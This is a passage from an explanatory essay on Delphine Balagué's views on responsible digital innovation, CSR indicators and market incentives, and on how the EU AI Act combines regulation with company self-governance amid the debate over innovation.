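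The Act also deals mainly with preventing harm, which *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility* distinguishes from blame for harm already done. Authorities can fine a company that neglects its duties, but the Act gives the candidate no compensation. To seek compensation, she would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination, and the explanation she obtained under Article 86 might be her best evidence.

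## How does she weigh innovation, company self-governance and law?

Balagué addressed this question most fully in a 2019 interview with *I'MTech*, around the time Good in Tech launched that September. She wanted companies to build responsibility into their technology from the start, and she expected consumers to reward those that did. She left open whether this would work better than regulation.

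### The argument of the interview

Balagué begins with corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's policy and reporting on its effects on society and the environment. Most companies have a CSR policy, she says, but few include many indicators on digital innovation. She finds this ironic, because companies in every sector are developing AI, connected objects and big data. The chair would therefore develop CSR indicators for digital innovation and a way to measure them.

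Because indicators only record what a company has already done, she also considers design. She says companies that develop AI don't always consider opacity, bias and discrimination, and end up with products that have a major impact on consumers. The chair researched "responsible by design" technology to prevent these problems from the start.

Balagué says the chair is studying every possible mode of governance to find out whether the company, the nation or Europe is the most appropriate level. She is particularly interested in governance inside the company. She says "we want to see whether" responsible design "would be more effective than international regulation", but she doesn't answer that question in the interview. She was comparing design with international regulation in general, not with the AI Act.

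She is much less tentative about the market. In the same answer, she treats it as known that consumers are more likely to buy from a responsible company. She adds that businesses reluctant to comply with European rules must understand that consumers accept technology more readily when it is more responsible. Her example is connected health devices, which were selling more slowly than expected in Europe because consumers were uneasy about the use of their data.

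The example suggests that distrust can hold back sales, but it doesn't show that a more responsible device would have sold better, since people may also have found the devices expensive or not very useful. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, had already applied for more than a year, so strict legal protection had not been enough to reassure buyers.

The GDPR is her only example of something that had already changed how companies behave. She says it showed that Europe can make regulations change, and that Europe's rules on personal data had affected people working in Silicon Valley. The GDPR can have this effect because it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It also requires companies to protect data "by design", so European law already combined regulation and design, the two things she wanted to compare.

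Her last condition is that responsibility must not slow innovation, because companies would not accept it if it did. She does not say that regulation slows innovation.

### From CSR indicators to a framework

France's CSR Platform, which advises the government, supports her starting point. It found that companies had not integrated digital issues into their CSR strategies, even though the digital transition affected all of them. In another opinion, it recommended voluntary tools for companies, such as standards, charters and self-diagnosis.

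Balagué went further when quoted in I'MTech's undated article *Innovation in health*, arguing that complying with data law is not enough. She wants to measure the good and bad effects of each new technology on the environment and society, and suggests that companies could include the measurement criteria in their CSR reporting to track changes over time. The checks would cover the training data, the neural network's architecture, the interface and the algorithm's energy use.

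A fuller scheme came later. Haidar and Balagué (2025), in *A framework to implement Responsible Digital Innovation*, drew on 18 interviews with companies. They divide responsible innovation into five dimensions:

- a company strategy for it
- responsible design
- organisational challenges and performance indicators
- responsibility towards end users
- catalysts

They split these into 25 sub-dimensions and illustrate them with company practices. This gives managers something more concrete than the 2019 interview did, but interviews about good practice cannot show that the practices reduce harm. The choice of indicator also matters. A recruitment company could report that 95% of its engineers had taken an ethics course, or it could report how often its software wrongly rejects women and men. The first figure is easier to improve but provides almost no information about how the software treats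 applicants.

In *L'innovation numérique responsable pour un monde plus durable* (2025), Balagué and Haidar think that responsible innovation can improve practices but that many obstacles remain. In *Managing the risks of generative AI*, a review of 76 articles, Haidar and Balagué identify five sources of risk inside companies, including an "enterprise readiness gap" and "shadow GenAI governance". Those labels suggest that some companies are adopting generative AI faster than they can govern it.

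### The chair's European model

Good in Tech linked its premise that responsible technology enlarges markets to a political aim, creating a European alternative to the American and Chinese models. On the Institut Louis Bachelier project page, the chair describes that alternative as a combination of sustainability, responsibility and trust.

Balagué's own remarks in the interview are milder. She says that the chair defends "a European vision of digital innovation", that China is less interested in these issues, and that major American institutions are working on them.

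The chair's programme doesn't define the two foreign models. In The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law, draws the usual contrast between an American approach that relies on the market, a Chinese one that relies on state coordination and a European one that relies on rights. The European Commission now says the AI Act positions Europe to play a leading role globally. The chair had a similar ambition, but its version depended on selling responsible products as well as writing rules.

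### Where the market argument works

Consumers can reward responsible technology only if they can recognise it. They also need a reason to care, which is strongest when they would suffer the harm themselves.

Hospitals come close to meeting both conditions, because a doctor can judge whether an explanation is clear and has to answer for the result. A supplier that explains its software better should therefore win customers. In the health article, Balagué discusses two French start-ups, Aiintense and BrainTale, whose software supports decisions in intensive care and measures brain lesions. She says that their models are not fully explainable, and that this hinders their use by intensive care units, which need to understand an algorithm before making major decisions about patients. Even so, she reports from her interviews that designers are often not interested in explaining algorithms to users.

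Connected health devices are a harder case. Buyers suffer if the company misuses their data, but they cannot see what happens on its servers. A careless company can make the same promise about data as an honest one and charge less.

The argument is weakest in recruitment. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs, and its software wrongly rejects 30 capable women. The employer can still fill the jobs with good people and may never notice the mistake. A fairer tool that costs €5,000 more a year would help the women, but they don't choose the software. Unless the employer fears a lawsuit or bad publicity, it has little financial reason to buy the fairer tool.

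Balagué's own statements show the same difference between sectors. In the health article, she says that "taking into account ethical criteria does not reduce the performance of algorithms" and helps a product gain acceptance. But her slides list a trade-off between performance and fairness, and in a 2022 article she, John-Mathews and Cardon doubt that companies will make costly fairness corrections without a binding mechanism. These statements are compatible if the first is about medical tools that doctors must understand and trust. Read as a general rule for AI, the first statement would contradict her later work.

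### What the evidence shows

The best argument for combining the market with law is that regulation can assure people of quality they cannot check themselves. Airline passengers, for example, can trust a system that inspects aircraft for them. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* put the risk of a fatal crash at one in 25,000 departures for American and Canadian passengers in 1959, and at one in 29 million for American and EU passengers in recent years. They argue that good regulation is the foundation of innovation because it gives companies legal certainty and earns the public's trust.

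Aviation is a comparison that favours the argument, because aircraft also improved for technical reasons and a crash is impossible to hide, whereas a rejected applicant rarely learns that an algorithm was wrong. Two of the paper's four authors work for the online classifieds group Adevinta, so at least some people in industry share the view. However, a large company can afford compliance more easily than a start-up.

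Research on the GDPR, however, suggests that regulation can reduce innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that half as many new apps entered in the quarters after it took effect. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or barely used, but the fall in new apps is still a real loss because nobody can tell in advance which of them would have become valuable.

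Privacy law can create markets too. An article in Internet Policy Review argues that Brazil's law, which reproduces the GDPR, compels companies to innovate in privacy-protecting technology. It also recommends a policy favouring local products to give Brazilian firms better opportunities, so a country that writes a rule doesn't automatically get the business the rule creates. That is a problem for the chair's hope that a European model would benefit European companies.

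Together, these findings fit a narrower version of Balagué's argument, in which regulation can increase demand for responsible products but also reduce the number of companies able to supply them.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping purely voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over 50%. For the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so this figure may understate what they do. But that secrecy also means outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a voluntary commitment.

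Those companies develop general AI models and attract far more attention than most suppliers of recruitment software. Less visible companies probably feel less pressure to keep their word. In *The ethical innovator*, Ernst and Matter (2025) observe that companies often neglect the negative effects of digital technology even as the public and regulators demand more accountability.

### How the AI Act combines law and self-governance

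The AI Act combines regulation with governance inside companies. It imposes legal duties but leaves companies to do much of the detailed work and many of the first checks.

| Type of AI | Where the detailed rules come from | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software | Mainly technical standards | The software company |
| Remote biometric identification | Mainly technical standards | The company if it follows the official standards, otherwise an outside body |
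| General-purpose models | A voluntary code of practice, or the company's own method | The company |
| Low-risk systems, such as spam filters | Voluntary codes of conduct | The company, if it chooses to |

A company that makes recruitment software will have to examine its own quality management and technical documentation, declare that the product complies and attach the CE mark, without needing approval from an outside body. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The fines make this self-assessment stronger than a CSR report, but enforcement still depends on authorities finding violations.

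Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, studied 436 ethics charters and interviewed experts who were drafting the standards for the Act. She found that private standards bodies were making value judgements that were labelled as technical, and that large multinationals had disproportionate influence in these bodies. Academics and civil society groups struggled to find the time and money to take part.

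The drafters also tended to avoid difficult choices by keeping the standards general. Gornet warns that the main standard could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. If she is right, Balagué's complaint about ethical principles would apply to the standards too. A company that had promised fairness would look to the law for a definition, then to the standard for details, and find only another general promise of fairness. Gornet recommends standards for particular uses, which would fit Balagué's demand for context. A standard for recruitment, for example, could specify which groups and error rates a company must compare. Gornet last updated her thesis in March 2025, when the standards were still unfinished, so her warning is about where they were heading and she could not assess the final texts.

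A code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed, while Meta declined and has to show compliance in another way. The White House commitments, by contrast, had no comparable law behind them.

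Balagué's CSR indicators could be most useful for the many AI systems that face few or no specific duties under the Act. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes for these systems, with clear objectives and performance indicators, and mentions environmental sustainability and inclusive design. She proposed something similar in 2019, though there is no evidence that her work influenced Article 95.

Europe now has a law that requires companies to design high-risk AI responsibly, so her original question, which compares design with regulation, no longer makes much sense. A more useful question would be how much outside checking companies need before their internal governance works. Her co-author Haidar similarly treats legislation and responsible management as joint foundations in a work he wrote alone, *An integrative theoretical framework for responsible artificial intelligence*.

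Researchers could test this with recruitment software. They could measure error rates for different groups before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 and again two years later, and compare companies that only assess themselves with those that also hire outside auditors. Careful companies are more likely to hire auditors, so the earlier measurements would be essential.

### Does Europe regulate instead of investing?

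Balagué's condition that responsibility must not slow innovation has since become the main point of contention over the Act. No record shows which side she takes.

In 2023, while the Act was still a bill, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said it carried a strong risk of hampering innovation, and President Macron agreed with him on stage (Jacquemelle, 2023). That June, 150 business leaders, scientists and other AI figures warned in an open letter that the bill could threaten Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Others thought it too lenient towards developers (Charistakis, 2025).

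Mensch now accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Mistral is one of those competitors, but the economic point is sound. A compliance bill of €100,000 is 10% of revenue for a company that earns €1 million and 0.01% for one that earns €1 billion.

A more serious criticism, which Rangone describes in The Regulatory Review, is that the Commission had little money for large-scale innovation and so relied on regulation instead. It wrote rules for finished AI products while Europe lacked the capital, computing power, data and talent to make them. This criticism holds even if the AI Act has deterred no investors. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, adds that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that this year's amendments are mostly cosmetic.

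Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, gives the strongest reply. She agrees that Europe needs far more investment but denies that looser rules would provide it. She blames fragmented markets, cautious venture capital and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider holds 2%. She argues that weakening the rules would leave these problems in place, reduce people's protection and destroy the EU's credibility as a regulator. Barichella (2025), in a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, similarly defends the Act as an imperfect but real attempt at democratic control.

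Venture capitalists put $68 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, but only $15 billion in China and $8 billion in the EU. The Act became law only in 2024, so its duties cannot have caused that gap, which supports Csernatoni on this point. But investors had known about the bill since 2021, and Csernatoni concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters some of them.

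Her argument about credibility also depends on Europe keeping its rules stable. In an April 2026 interview for Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, the European commissioner Magnus Brunner rejected the claim that EU rules stifle innovation. Europe hopes to attract investors with rules that may be stricter than elsewhere but are stable and the same in every member state. Three months later, the EU postponed the high-risk rules at the last moment. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for compliance, while those that had waited got at least 16 more months.
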